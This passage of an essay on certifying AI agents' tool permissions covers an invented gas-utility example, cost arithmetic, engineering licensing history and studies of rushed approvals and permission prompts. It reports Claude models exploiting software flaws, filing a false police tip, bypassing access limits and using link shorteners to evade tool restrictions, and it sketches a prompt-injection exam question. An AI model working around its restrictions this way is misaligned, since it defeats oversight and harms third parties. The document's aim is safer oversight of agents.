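A certificate should keep these two sorts of statement apart, because a reader could mistake a good test result for a barrier. A barrier also lets the utility tolerate a higher failure rate than it could without one. If the agent misreads a broken main, the code still stops it from raising a regulator's setting by more than 10 kPa without approval.

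### Deciding which tools need a signature

A signature on every tool would be a waste of money. Suppose that a harmful event has a yearly probability p and would cost H. The expected harm is then p × H a year. If certification prevents a share r of that harm and costs c a year, it pays when

r × p × H > c

If we use invented figures for the set-point tool of p = 0.5%, H = $2 million and c = $3,000, the expected harm is $10,000 a year. Certification must prevent more than 30% of that harm to be worth its cost. The results for the other two tools, whose figures are also invented, are very different.

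| Tool | p | H | Expected yearly harm | c | Share r needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read sensors | 1% | $10,000 | $100 | $500 | 500% |
| Draft work orders | 5% | $20,000 | $1,000 | $1,500 | 150% |
| Change set points | 0.5% | $2 million | $10,000 | $3,000 | 30% |

The first two tools don't justify a signature, because it would have to prevent more than 100% of the harm. A dispatcher already reads each work order before a crew acts on it, which keeps the likely damage small. The calculation should cover everything one agent can do, though, because looking up a salary and sending an email might not justify a signature separately but might together.

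The cost depends heavily on how often the certificate lapses. If each review costs $750, $3,000 pays for two scheduled reviews a year and two more after changes. If the supplier replaces the model every month and each replacement needs a full review, the cost rises to $9,000 a year and certification has to prevent 90% of the harm. This is another reason to repeat only the tests that a change affects.

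The least certain number is p, the yearly chance of an accident, because a new agent has no accident record. At p = 0.1%, certifying the set-point tool could never pay for itself, and at p = 2% it would need to prevent only 7.5% of the harm to do so. Reasonable people could defend either figure. It may be easier to work out how high p must be for certification to pay for itself. If the utility thinks certification would prevent half the harm, p must be above 0.3%, or about one in 333. An engineer who knows the network may be able to judge whether p is above that without estimating it exactly.

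The share r is also uncertain, and evidence on it has to come from fields where people already sign. The share should include only what certification adds, so if the utility would test unit conversion anyway, the benefits of that test don't count.

H depends on whose losses count. In the example, suppose $1.5 million of the $2 million falls on households and businesses that the utility does not have to compensate. The utility's expected loss is then $2,500 a year, so it would not pay $3,000 for a certificate even if the certificate prevented every accident. Society would still gain if certification prevented more than 30% of the harm. This gap between the utility's losses and society's is the best economic argument for making certification compulsory for some tools, and it would shrink if the utility had to pay for all the damage it caused.

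Regulators might find it simpler to sort agents into tiers, as Erik P does. His top tier covers threats to life, critical infrastructure and large financial systems, and requires a third-party assessment. The bottom tier covers limited, reversible actions and needs only basic checks. He also wants stricter checks for anything irreversible, noting that people can often undo a payment, seldom an email, and never a physical movement. Regulators using tiers wouldn't have to guess p, but they would have to give a well-protected valve the same review as a poorly protected one in the same tier.

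### Anthropic's October report

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) gives some idea of what a certificate like this could catch. It describes four types of unintended action by the company's Claude models. The models used flaws in outside software to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, got around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to escape limits in their own web-fetching tool. Anthropic considered the real-world impact minimal.

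A certifier had the best chance of foreseeing that Claude Haiku 4.5 might submit a false police tip through a web form. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved* (2026) describes how the model was inventing and performing example tasks on randomly selected web pages on 18 July. The model sent a police department an invented tip about an unsolved homicide. Its instructions banned logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but they "did not rule out form submissions", according to a passage of the report quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026).

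Someone could have noticed this gap without knowing anything about the model, because the agent could submit forms, the pages were random, and some forms on the web go to the police. The gap is easier to spot in hindsight, since a reviewer looking at five sensible bans has to think of the sixth, and there might be a hundred candidates. The gas utility's policy avoids this problem because its sixth rule blocks everything that the other five do not allow. A certifier could decline to sign any policy that is only a list of bans.

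Nobody can write a list of permitted websites for an agent that has to work on random ones. The policy could still permit only certain actions, such as opening pages and following links, and the wrapper could block submissions on any site outside a test environment. The agent then couldn't do some of the example tasks, which is a drawback if the purpose is to see how it handles forms.

The draft's tests would probably have missed the link shorteners. According to Park, the fetching tool limited the length of web addresses, and the models used link shorteners to stay within the limit. Each call complied, so a test of 500 forbidden calls would have found nothing wrong. In most of the report's cases, the models likewise worked around an obstacle instead of stopping when they could not finish a task in the way they had been given. Anthropic calls this persistence. To find it, a certifier has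 to give the agent tasks that it cannot complete within the rules and see what it tries. The draft should include such a test, for example one in which the set-point tool refuses every call for an hour while the pressure falls.

The flaws in outside software are harder for a certificate to cover. A certifier could have recognised that a web-fetching tool can do more than read, because a web request can make the receiving server do something. But the certifier could not have known which of millions of sites had a flaw. Restricting the agent to approved sites would have helped, and a separate check on outgoing requests might have too, but both would have been a burden on tasks that require searching the open web.

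According to Park, Anthropic thought that clearer statements of the target, the permitted actions and the network limits might have prevented some of the failures. It added that users give models ambiguous tasks every day, so it also relies on training and automated filters. This seems right, because a certifier can insist on clear rules for a gas network but can specify much less when the job is "research this topic".

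Bot Mutiny reports that the police were angry about both the tip and the delay, and called the two months it took to detect and report the tip "unacceptable". Anthropic turned off live internet access in its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring worked. Under the draft, missing the weekly log review would breach a condition of the certificate, and the utility would have to switch off the set-point tool immediately. But a weekly review only helps if the reviewer would recognise a bad tool call among the ordinary ones.

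### The Binance theft

In October 2026, thieves stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. According to the company, the attack involved a fake job interview, an employee's compromised computer and an internal AI tool (Betz, 2026, *Binance details how a fake job interview led to a $6.3B crypto*). Radar Digital's *Binance details US$ 6.34 billion attack and fake interview* (2026) reports that the attackers had compromised engineers' computers for months and used the tool to reach the systems that held customers' cryptocurrency. Unauthorised withdrawals continued for nearly four hours.

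No review of the tool would have revealed the fake interview, but a certifier could have asked beforehand which systems the tool could reach and what a thief with one engineer's login could do through it. Any route from the tool to the systems holding the money would have been the review's most important finding, even if nobody had heard of an attack like this.

A fingerprint might not have detected the theft. It detects changes to the tool, but a thief who controls an engineer's computer may be able to use an unaltered tool as the engineer would. The certificate could have remained valid throughout. Delegated credentials have the same weakness, since they prove which account gave permission but not who was using that account.

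An hourly limit on withdrawals, enforced outside the AI tool, would have worked better. It would have applied to the thieves as well as to the engineers. Withdrawals totaled $6.3 billion in nearly four hours, or more than $1.5 billion an hour. The limit would have been high, because an exchange has to let customers make large withdrawals, but it could have given staff time to notice. Requiring a second engineer's approval would have helped less if the thieves controlled that engineer's computer too.

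It is also debatable how much this was a failure of AI permissions. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, a security expert said Binance's own AI tools had become part of the hack. But an ordinary script with the same access could have been just as dangerous. If only AI tools needed a certificate, a company could avoid the requirement by giving the same access to something else.

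Cabral (2026) reports in *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used in $6.3bn* that Binance afterwards rebuilt systems and withdrew the affected engineers' credentials. A certificate could make such withdrawals automatic by suspending a user's access to the tool whenever there are signs that someone has tampered with the user's computer.

The theft shows that the gas utility's draft is wrong to assume that the duty engineer is always the person approving changes. Someone with that engineer's login could approve any set point in the permitted range and move all twelve regulators to 220 kPa at once. The draft's simulation went only 10 kPa above normal. Before signing, the certifier should have the utility rerun it with every regulator at 220 kPa, and then with every regulator at 180 kPa. If either result is unsafe, rule 3 needs a narrower range.

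## What a certifier would have to know

Whoever wrote the gas utility's certificate had to know how a regulator behaves when a main breaks, how the code counts a day, and what a thief could do with one engineer's login. An ordinary engineering licence covers only part of that. The United States offered a licensing exam for software engineers from 2013 to 2019, then dropped it because hardly anyone took it. An exam for the narrower job of certifying agents' tools would avoid several of its problems, but it would probably also attract few candidates unless the law required certifiers' signatures.

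### The case for licensing

NSPE wants people who design, develop, deploy or oversee AI systems with "a direct impact on public safety" to meet the standards of a professional engineering licence. It argues that licensing would ensure these people have the necessary qualifications and experience and can be held to account. The requirement would clearly cover the gas utility's certifier, but not someone who approves an agent that books meeting rooms. NSPE also wants upgrades to meet the same standard of care as the original launch, which for an agent could mean several reviews a year.

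In comments to NIST on managing AI risks, NSPE asked for a licensed engineer or "duly certified" individual with authority to approve or reject a project's process and methods. In comments to the White House's budget office, NSPE opposed relying on voluntary standards and proposed that a third party verify AI systems, with a professional engineer in responsible charge of the risk evaluation. That wording could solve the problem with downloaded tools, since a certifier can directly control and supervise the evaluation of a wrapper that a stranger wrote.

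Chinmayi Sharma (2025), a law professor at Fordham University, would go much further and require a licence from anyone who builds commercial AI products. A federal board would decide what counts as AI engineering, including whether compiling training data or testing a model would need a licence. Academic research and open-source work would be exempt. The profession would write detailed technical and ethical standards, its tribunals would discipline members who broke them, and engineers would owe malpractice duties to people harmed by their products.

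Her main argument is that a licence would give AI engineers more power within companies. She thinks they build bad systems either because they don't know how to build better ones or because their employers tell them not to. A hospital can't make a doctor see twice as many patients if that would mean committing malpractice. A licensed AI engineer could refuse an order on the same grounds, and could take the licence to another employer.

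Sharma's example of incompetence is the rush to build AI tools for COVID-19 in 2020. Developers produced hundreds within months, including some that they built, tested and deployed within four weeks. One review she cites examined 62 models for diagnosing the disease or predicting its course and found none fit for clinical use. Many of the errors were basic errors in training or testing, which a competent reviewer could have caught. This supports having a qualified reviewer, but it doesn't show that every developer needs a licence.

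In *Licensing AI Engineers*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2024) saw the appeal of a draft of her article but doubted that licensing was feasible. One of his readers, Adrian Gropper, suggested licensing the people who apply AI for a client instead of those who develop it, much as doctors prescribe drugs that companies make. A certifier would be this kind of professional, because they would judge whether particular software suits a particular gas network.

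### Texas and the software engineering exam

In June 1998, the Texas engineering board made software engineering a licensable discipline. According to J. B. Thompson, the rules took effect on 18 July and the board accepted applications from 1 August. A licence allowed software engineers to call themselves engineers in public, offer engineering consultancy, and work on public projects.

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a large society of computing professionals, opposed the idea. In May 1999, its council decided not to endorse licensing at that time. *Not Now, Not Like This* explained the decision to members. The council thought licensing was premature and would not make software more reliable. In June 2000, the ACM withdrew from a joint committee on the profession with the IEEE Computer Society because it thought the committee had become too closely associated with licensing.

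An ACM task force then studied licensing for people who write safety-critical software, and unanimously rejected it. In *Should Software Engineers Be Licensed?* (2002), its chairs, Knight and Leveson, objected first to the exams. Candidates had to pass an eight-hour test of engineering fundamentals that included chemistry, fluid mechanics and thermodynamics. The examiners typically took three years to update an exam, and used only multiple-choice questions because candidates had legally challenged subjective marking. Knight and Leveson doubted that any such test could measure skill in safety-critical software. They also pointed out that almost everyone who wrote this software worked for a company or the government and would be exempt.

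In *A Rice University Perspective on Software Engineering Licensing*, two Rice professors reported that four years of licensing in Texas had had "practically no effect, either positive or negative". None of their students had asked about it. The professors had been sceptical of licensing from the start and relied on their own students and contacts instead of a survey, but the national exam later drew similarly little interest.

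Ten state boards supported creating the software engineering licensing exam, according to C+S Engineer's *NCEES approves new P.E. exam in software engineering*. Laplante predicted in *Safe and secure software systems* that at least ten states would require licences for certain software engineers by 2013, and that the rest would probably follow within a few years. The exam began in 2013, but demand never reached that scale. By early 2018, 81 candidates had taken it in five sittings, and only 19 had registered for the next one. NCEES must review any exam that attracts fewer than 50 first-time candidates in each of two consecutive sittings, and it decided to end this one after April 2019.

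NCEES gave low numbers as its reason but did not explain why they were low. Aaron Collins, a member of IEEE-USA's licensure committee, blamed the fundamentals exam, for which many competent software engineers were unprepared. He recommended the computer engineering exam to those who could pass it. The exemptions probably mattered at least as much, because a programmer whose employer doesn't require a licence has little reason to study thermodynamics for an exam.

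Since then, agents have begun to operate the kind of equipment that engineers already need a licence to design. Licensing boards have begun issuing guidance on AI, and Massachusetts has ended its exemption for risky gas work. But the national software exam has not returned. Texas still listed software engineering on its licensing board's website in 2025, according to an archived copy of the TBPELS site.

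### Old objections and a narrower job

Knight and Leveson asked who would need a licence in a large software project, since it involves designers, programmers, testers and managers. If a certifier signed for the project, only the certifier would need one. They acknowledged that in civil engineering, only the person who authorises a design for submission has to be licensed, however many people worked on it.

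Their objection about knowledge is harder to answer. In 2001, experts had not agreed on a comprehensive body of knowledge for safety-critical software, and a committee writing one for software engineering had left out the special requirements of such software. The law professor Bryan Choi has similar doubts about judging AI engineers by a professional standard of care, because their field is young and lacks consensus. Sharma replies that these are reasons to create a profession, which would push the field to develop standards. She says that doctors prescribe some drugs without knowing why they work, and that a minimum standard is valuable even if it only prevents the worst errors.

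Her reply is only partly convincing. A board that starts examining people before anyone has agreed on standards may test whatever is easiest to mark. But much of the necessary knowledge about tools already exists. A certifier can notice that a wrapper fails to convert units without having a theory of how language models reason. The model's judgement is the least understood part, and the gas utility's certificate gives only a measured error rate for it.

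Any exam could quickly go out of date. If it were updated every three years, candidates in 2026 could be answering questions written before developers began publishing tools for the Model Context Protocol in late 2024. The exam could concentrate on ideas that change slowly, such as giving each user only the access they need, and leave current protocols to a yearly refresher. Sharma also wants professional bodies rather than legislatures to set standards, because medical guidelines became hard to update when legislatures wrote them into statute.

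Licensing can also protect existing licence holders from competition. Sharma accepts that this happens and cites a finding that US cosmetologists need, on average, ten times as many days of training as emergency medical technicians. Her safeguards include public members on the board, as many non-practising engineers as practising ones, and antitrust enforcement by the Federal Trade Commission. These would help, but a board still has to decide how hard to make the exam. If it is too hard, certifiers will be scarce and expensive, and fewer tools will be worth certifying. If it tests only minimal competence, Knight and Leveson's criticism that such an exam would do little for the quality of safety-critical software applies.

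Local licences also have limited reach. Warden (2026), in *Why the software industry needs a lot of regulation*, notes that people can write code anywhere and deploy it everywhere, and that the United States has about two million software engineers compared with 200,000 civil engineers. Sharma's federal licence would replace 50 state ones but would do little about a developer abroad. Warden suggests that large buyers, many of them in government, should demand quality standards from suppliers, wherever those suppliers are.

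Licensing the person who certifies the deployment would be simpler, because the gas main is in the northern district no matter where the wrapper came from. Florida already treats outsourced engineering this way. According to Zana Raybon, who heads the state's engineering board, a team overseas can do the drafting or analysis, but a Florida-licensed engineer must review, oversee and seal the final work. Licensing the certifier would help less with a coding agent whose users are in a dozen countries, since it isn't obvious which country's certifier should sign.

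Even a well-qualified certifier can be overruled. Warden observes that an executive who wants to ship dangerous software can ignore an engineer's objections and replace the engineer. He would give every project a single owner, usually the technical lead, who could veto decisions that affect safety. Executives could still fire that owner, but he thinks a written objection based on a recognised code of ethics would make later lawsuits against the company more likely to succeed.

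Licensed engineers have a firmer duty to object. If someone overrules an engineer's judgement and endangers the public, North Carolina requires the engineer to tell the employer or client, other affected parties and the regulators about the possible consequences, according to ethics training from the state's transportation department (NCDOT). A company could put a similar duty in its handbook, but it would be less likely to enforce a requirement that employees report the company to a regulator.

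### What engineering boards require of licensees who use AI

Boards have so far concentrated on engineers who use AI in their own work. NCEES adopted a position statement in 2025 saying that licensees keep ultimate responsibility for decisions, must not use AI to practise outside their competence, and must independently check its output before implementing it. The Idaho Board of Professional Engineers and Professional Land Surveyors sent the statement to licensees in January 2026 with a letter, *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying* (2026). Idaho had not made any of the statement law, but the board thought licensees should know about it. Engineers Europe's *Advice Note on AI* (2026) also leaves responsibility for the final decision with the engineer.

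North Carolina's licensing board asks for more in its *Guidelines on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying Services* (2025). A licensee who uses AI must be able to reproduce its output without any AI program. The licensee should also verify the input data, keep detailed records, and use AI only on projects they were already competent to do.

This is a good rule for an engineer who asks AI to calculate the load on a beam, because the engineer can repeat the calculation before construction. It is difficult to apply to an agent that moves a valve at night, because nobody sees the decision until it has taken effect. The gas utility's certifier could still follow the rule for the limits of 180 and 220 kPa, because an ordinary network simulation can calculate the resulting pressures.

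The most detailed requirements come from Newfoundland and Labrador's engineering regulator, PEGNL, which approved its *Practice Guideline for the Use of AI in Professional Work* (2026) in May. The guideline applies to professional work that relies on AI, including monitoring and control systems, and engineers who don't follow it could face discipline. They must test a tool on problems with known answers, find out how sensitive it is to changes in its inputs, look for unusual cases and ways it could fail, check for bias, and document the results.

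PEGNL accepts that engineers often can't inspect the internal logic of a language model. For tools based on one, it expects them to investigate the supplier, show that the tool suits the job, and document any outside sources it draws on. They must also do more human review and have the tool's outputs independently checked before anyone relies on them. As in North Carolina, that last requirement is much better suited to an agent that recommends actions than to one that takes them.

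PEGNL defines "AI competency" as the knowledge, skills and judgement needed to select, validate, deploy and oversee AI systems within one's own discipline. A certifier would need much the same competency, but PEGNL relies on engineers to judge whether they have it and examines the evidence if someone complains.

Security is a large part of certifying tools, but there is less guidance on it. Raybon wrote in October 2025 that Florida's engineering codes and licensure requirements still mostly did not cover cybersecurity, even though engineers increasingly design systems that attackers can reach.

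### A possible exam

An exam for certifiers could have four papers that everyone takes and a fifth on the field in which the agent works.

| Subject | What the candidate should be able to do | Sample question |
|---|---|---|
| Access control | Find everything a policy permits, including through a combination of tools | A trainee may only read sensors. Which calls could the trainee get the agent to make? |
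| Hostile inputs | Trace text written by outsiders to the actions it could cause | The utility lets the agent read contractors' notes, and one contains an order to raise regulator 7. What would stop it? |
| Failure analysis | Predict what follows when each part fails | The far sensor sticks at a low reading. How far can the pressure rise before a person has to approve a change? |
| Testing of agents | Design a test and say how much its result proves | An agent made no mistakes in 50 simulated main breaks. What error rate does that rule out? |
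| The field (here, gas) | Judge whether permitted actions are safe in the real system | Could all twelve regulators safely stay at 220 kPa on a summer night? |

The answer to the third question is 10 or 20 kPa in one night, depending on how the code counts a day. The answer to the fourth is an error rate above about 6% (3/50, by the rule of thumb for clean test runs).

The computer engineering exam that Collins recommends already covers some of this, including software design, computer security, exception handling and networks. His list of topics doesn't include testing a system that may behave differently each time. For continuing education, Texas Tech offers courses on AI ethics in engineering, and NSPE's *AI and the Licensed Engineer* (2026) was an October webinar worth one hour of credit. NSPE's working group was still gathering views on agents and other kinds of AI, and developing guidance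 from them. A one-hour webinar can introduce the subject, but it isn't enough preparation for certifying a gas valve.

Multiple-choice questions would suit some of the syllabus, such as the arithmetic of test results. For the rest, a practical exam could avoid disputes over subjective marking. Examiners could plant faults in sample wrappers and policies and ask candidates to find them. Candidates could also write a series of tool calls meant to get past a limit, and a computer could run them to see whether they succeed.

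The exam would need enough planted faults to separate good candidates from lucky ones. Suppose that a candidate finds each fault with probability q, independently of the others, and has to find at least 16 out of 20 to pass. The chance of passing is then

P(pass) = Σₖ₌₁₆²⁰ C(20, k) qᵏ (1 − q)²⁰⁻ᵏ

where C(20, k) is the number of ways to choose k faults from 20. A candidate who finds 90% of faults on average passes about 96% of the time, and one who finds 60% passes about 5% of the time. If the exam had only ten faults and a pass mark of eight, the weaker candidate would pass about 17% of the time. Some of the samples should have no faults, so that nobody can pass by objecting to everything.

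Such an exam can test only for faults the examiners have thought of. They could add new ones from incident reports each year, which would also address the complaint about slow updates. Anthropic's false police tip would make a good question. The examiners could list the five sensible bans in full and ask the candidate to find the missing one.

### One signature or two

Some people could pass both the software papers and the gas paper, and a utility that employs one of them should let that person sign alone. The most dangerous faults in the gas example involve both subjects. A programmer would see nothing wrong with a wrapper that sends 205 to a controller, and a gas engineer would see nothing wrong with a pressure of 205 kPa. Someone who understands both subjects is much more likely to ask which unit the controller expects.

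Such people are probably uncommon, and an ordinary licence doesn't identify them. Knight and Leveson explain that in most states the licence reads only "Professional Engineer", and engineers judge for themselves which work they are competent to do. A gas engineer who has taken a short programming course might overestimate what they know, and the board would usually find out only after an accident. Massachusetts already requires gas engineers to understand the particular company's system, in addition to holding a licence. According to NCDOT, an engineer in North Carolina can accept a project that extends beyond their competence, but a licensee qualified in the other discipline must do that part of the work.

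When two certifiers sign, each may assume that the other has checked. Sharma gives the example of the 1981 collapse of walkways at the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City, which killed 114 people. An engineer had verbally approved an unsafe change to a part he was not managing, assuming that the person in charge of it would catch any mistakes. He later argued that each engineer was responsible only for their own part. The American Society of Civil Engineers' conduct committee rejected this and held the engineer whose seal approved the final design responsible for every part of the structure. Sharma would apply the same principle to whoever gives final approval to an AI product.

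The gas utility could therefore have two certifiers but make the gas engineer the lead, because the worst consequences would occur in the pipes. The lead would answer for the whole certificate, and both would sign for any item that neither could check alone.

| Item | Gas engineer | Software certifier |
|---|---|---|
| Pressures between 180 and 220 kPa are safe throughout the district | Signs | |
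| The wrapper refuses values outside that range | | Signs |
| Each controller receives values in the unit it expects | Signs | Signs |
| The simulated main breaks resemble real ones, and the test counts the agent's errors correctly | Signs | Signs |
| A thief with the duty engineer's login could not cause an unsafe pressure | Signs | Signs |

The software certifier and the gas engineer should test the joint items together. At each station, for example, the certifier could send a value while the engineer reads the gauge. If they only exchange written assurances, the certifier may confirm that the wrapper sends the right number, but neither of them will have checked what the valve does.

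If a second certifier's signature added $500 to each of the utility's four reviews a year, the annual cost would rise from $3,000 to $5,000, and certification would have to prevent half of the expected harm to justify its cost. The utility could save some of that by requiring both signatures only when a change affects a joint item. A new main in the district would usually need just the gas engineer, and a fix to the log's format would need just the software certifier. An agent that only manages calendars would need only a software certifier, if it needed a certificate at all.

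## Whether one person can review what they sign

A certifier who could pass all five papers of the exam may still lack the time to review a decision, the information to understand it, or the power to refuse it. For example, someone who had to review forty wrappers in four hours would have six minutes for each.

### Authority without capacity

In *The Responsibility Vacuum*, Romanchuk and Bondar (2026) analyse this problem for companies where agents write code and people approve it. In their model, authority is the formal right to decide, and capacity is the ability to understand the decision in the time available. Capacity requires attention and access to the original material, such as the code itself, as well as expertise.

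A responsibility vacuum exists when a decision happened and nobody had both authority over it and the capacity to understand it. In symbols:

Vacuum(D) ⇔ Occurred(D) ∧ ∀E: ¬(Authority(E, D) ∧ Capacity(E, D))

Here D is the decision, E is any person or body, ∀E means "for every E", ∧ means "and", and ¬ means "not". This can happen without anyone breaking a rule. The reviewer approves the change, the log records it, and every component works as designed.

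Romanchuk and Bondar call the resulting approvals "ritual review". The reviewer still approves or rejects the change, but relies on substitutes for understanding it, such as a green tick from the automatic tests. The record doesn't show whether the reviewer understood the change.

Their explanation compares two rates. G is the number of decisions that need approval in a given period, and H is the number that one person can properly understand in that time. Review works while G is no greater than H. Once G exceeds H by some factor τ, the time available for each decision falls below the minimum needed to understand it, and the reviewer starts signing off as a formality. Better tools and training can raise the threshold. But a company can run as many agents as it likes, while its reviewers' hours are limited, so G can always overtake H.

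The paper offers a model but no data, as Farrag and Saber point out, and its examples are schematic. Romanchuk and Bondar argue that they do not need to measure the threshold τ because it must exist somewhere. That may be true, but a company needs to know whether it is near the threshold. The model also assumes that someone must approve every decision individually. A certificate for a permission policy relaxes this assumption, because one signature covers every call the policy allows.

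A person with both the authority to approve work and the capacity to review it can still make a bad decision. The construction leader in the Merrimack Valley arguably had both, since he had to sign the review forms and had written the email about moving the sensing lines, but he still signed the forms.

### When approvals outrun the hours

Permission policies change less often than code, but a company with many agents can still overload a certifier. Suppose an invented company has 80 agents, and each agent's policy changes about once every eight weeks, which makes about ten changes a week. To review a change properly, the certifier reads the new rule and the code that enforces it, looks for dangerous combinations of tools, repeats the affected tests and writes down the results. This typically takes 90 minutes, so ten changes take up all of the 15 hours a week the certifier has for reviews.

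H = (15 × 60) / 90 = 10 changes a week

The certifier can just keep up. If the company adds agents but not certifiers, the time for each change shrinks.

| Agents | Changes a week | Minutes for each | What the certifier can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 10 | 90 | The full review |
| 120 | 15 | 60 | Everything except looking for new combinations |
| 160 | 20 | 45 | Read the rule and the code, and repeat one or two tests |
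| 400 | 50 | 18 | Read the rule and trust someone else's summary of the code |
| 1,200 | 150 | 6 | Check that the automatic tests passed |

If a person needs a minimum of 45 minutes to understand a change, then τ is 2 and ritual review begins above 20 changes a week.

The certifier could instead insist on 90 minutes per review and let a queue form. At 15 changes a week, the queue grows by five a week and reaches 65 after three months. Managers would notice the queue long before they noticed shallow reviews, so all the pressure on the certifier is towards shorter reviews.

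Romanchuk and Bondar's first remedy is to limit the number of decisions to what people can handle, which gives up some of the benefit of automation. The loss is smaller for permission policies than for code, because an agent can usually keep working under its old policy while a change waits. Urgent security fixes are the main exception, and a company could reserve a few of the certifier's hours for them.

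### What code reviewers catch

Researchers have studied code review for much longer than they have studied agents. Farrag and Saber summarise an analysis of 570 review comments at Microsoft in which 14% concerned defects and 29% concerned improvements to the code. In a second study, about 15% of comments concerned possible defects, and at least half were about making the code easier to maintain. These figures do not measure the share of defects that reviewers found, since even a perfect reviewer would report no defects in perfect code.

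Reviewers discuss security even less. According to *Security Defect Detection via Code Review* (2023), security defects made up less than 1% of the review discussion in OpenStack and Qt, two large open-source communities.

An experiment with planted faults gives a better idea of how often reviewers miss them. In *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* (2021), 146 participants reviewed a code change that contained a vulnerability, and 45% of them found it. Another 14% found it after the researchers told them it was there, and the other 41% didn't find it even then.

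Detection depended heavily on the kind of fault. Some participants were given code open to SQL injection, an attack in which someone hides database commands in ordinary input. Others were given code that accepted a quantity without checking that it was valid. Participants were seven times more likely to detect the SQL injection fault, and 91% of those who never found their fault had been given the unchecked quantity. The certifier of a set-point wrapper has to notice this harder kind of fault.

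Reviewers do better when they know what to look for. *Software Security during Modern Code Review* (2022) describes a related experiment with security instructions and checklists, which suggested that instructions could prompt developers to find vulnerabilities they would otherwise miss. A certificate that lists required tests would partly serve as such a checklist. How closely reviewers engage with a change also seems to matter. In three open-source projects that Farrag and Saber mention, components whose changes got little attention from reviewers had more defects after release, although those components may have differed in other ways.

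### Managers who reconfirm access rights

Many large organisations make managers review their staff's access rights every year or quarter and remove any that people no longer need. A certifier would do much the same when renewing an agent's permission policy. *To authorize or not authorize* (2014) used interviews to identify difficulties with these reviews, including the number of rights, their technical complexity, the frequency of the reviews, human error and exceptional cases.

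Groll (2025) presents data from one quarterly review at a European company with more than 15,000 employees, where 855 reviewers had 71,464 decisions to make. They kept 93.9% of the rights, removed 1.2% and left 4.8% undecided. A high approval rate proves little by itself, because most rights at a well-run company should be correct. But *Digital Nudges for Access Reviews* (Baumer, Reittinger and colleagues, 2024) reports that ten specialists estimated, on average, that 22.8% of access rights in medium and large organisations were excessive. Even if that estimate is far too high, the reviewers probably missed many excessive rights.

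Groll and his colleagues also built a program that compared each reviewer's choices with those of reviewers who had handled similar cases. In one large application, it flagged 33 approvals as suspicious, and experts confirmed that 30 were wrong. The program picked out the most doubtful cases, so these figures do not give the error rate for the whole review. One administrator had kept access rights for two employees who had left the company the month before. Their manager knew and had marked their other rights for removal, but nobody had told the administrator, so more time would not have helped him.

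Baumer and colleagues tested reviewers who did have the information. They gave 102 students a document about a fictitious marketing department and asked them to review 160 access rights, half of them excessive. The students took 22 minutes on average, or about eight seconds per right. Of the rights they kept, 21.6% were excessive, down from 50% before the review. That is still a lot of unnecessary access in a small department with clear instructions.

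Students who spent longer did not generally do better, though the six who finished within six minutes did much worse than the rest. The students also judged their own performance fairly accurately. A certificate might therefore usefully include the certifier's confidence in each part of the review, since a certifier who was rushed would probably know it.

### Permission prompts

When an agent asks for permission during a task, users nearly always grant it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* put the approval rate in its coding agent at 93%, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) later put it at 97%. Most of these requests are harmless, so a careful user would approve most of them too.

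To find out whether users would notice a dangerous request, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Of these testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. Testers blocked about 17% of the commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The decline fits Romanchuk and Bondar's account of overload, but testers failed to block most of the commands even early in a session.

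Anthropic was making the case for a product that replaces these prompts, and the testers might have been more careful on their own projects. Still, working developers report similar behavior. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers in August and September 2026, and 64% said they often approved at least one type of agent action without close review. So did 61% of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code.

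In the survey, the 65 developers who worked on safety-critical systems reported more approval without close review than the other developers did for six of the seven types of action. The sample was not representative, and the survey cannot explain this result. These developers may rely on other safeguards, but Wu and colleagues found no sign that developers who gave agents more freedom compensated with more safeguards.

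*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that repeated approval may reflect fatigue, habit or pressure to deliver rather than trust. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these cases the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt did not give the user enough to judge by. A request to run a file called setup.py, for example, looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code is in the file to run.

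Anthropic's most encouraging figure is that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval. Plans come up less often than commands and describe something the user cares about and understands. Some rejections may only reflect a change of mind, but people evidently read what they are approving when it is worth reading. A permission policy is more like a plan than a command, which is a reason to ask a certifier to review policies.

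### Certifying rules instead of actions

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested whether people make better decisions when they set rules in advance. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved every action. A second group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories, such as spending money or deleting something. A third group had an AI model decide which actions needed their approval.

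The group with rules blocked about 40% of the unwanted actions, compared with about 60% for the group that had to review every action. People in the group with rules had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed the decision. They then approved two-thirds of the unwanted actions they were asked about. A person had approved 133 of the 148 unwanted actions that went ahead.

The participants were members of the public working with four very broad categories, and Yan added some people to the group with rules after random assignment ended. A certifier could write much narrower rules. But a policy full of "ask" rules only moves the work from the certifier to whoever is on duty. At the gas utility, the fifth rule sends requests for larger pressure changes to the duty engineer. Before signing, the certifier should estimate how many requests that will produce on a cold night and consider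 whether the engineer will have enough information to refuse one.

The certifier also has to check how the software decides which rule applies. Yan's program used a language model to sort tools into categories from their descriptions. In tests of "never" rules, the program failed to block 14% of the tools it should have blocked. A person could approve a sensible rule without realising that the software does not apply it to the most dangerous tool.

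### Limits in code

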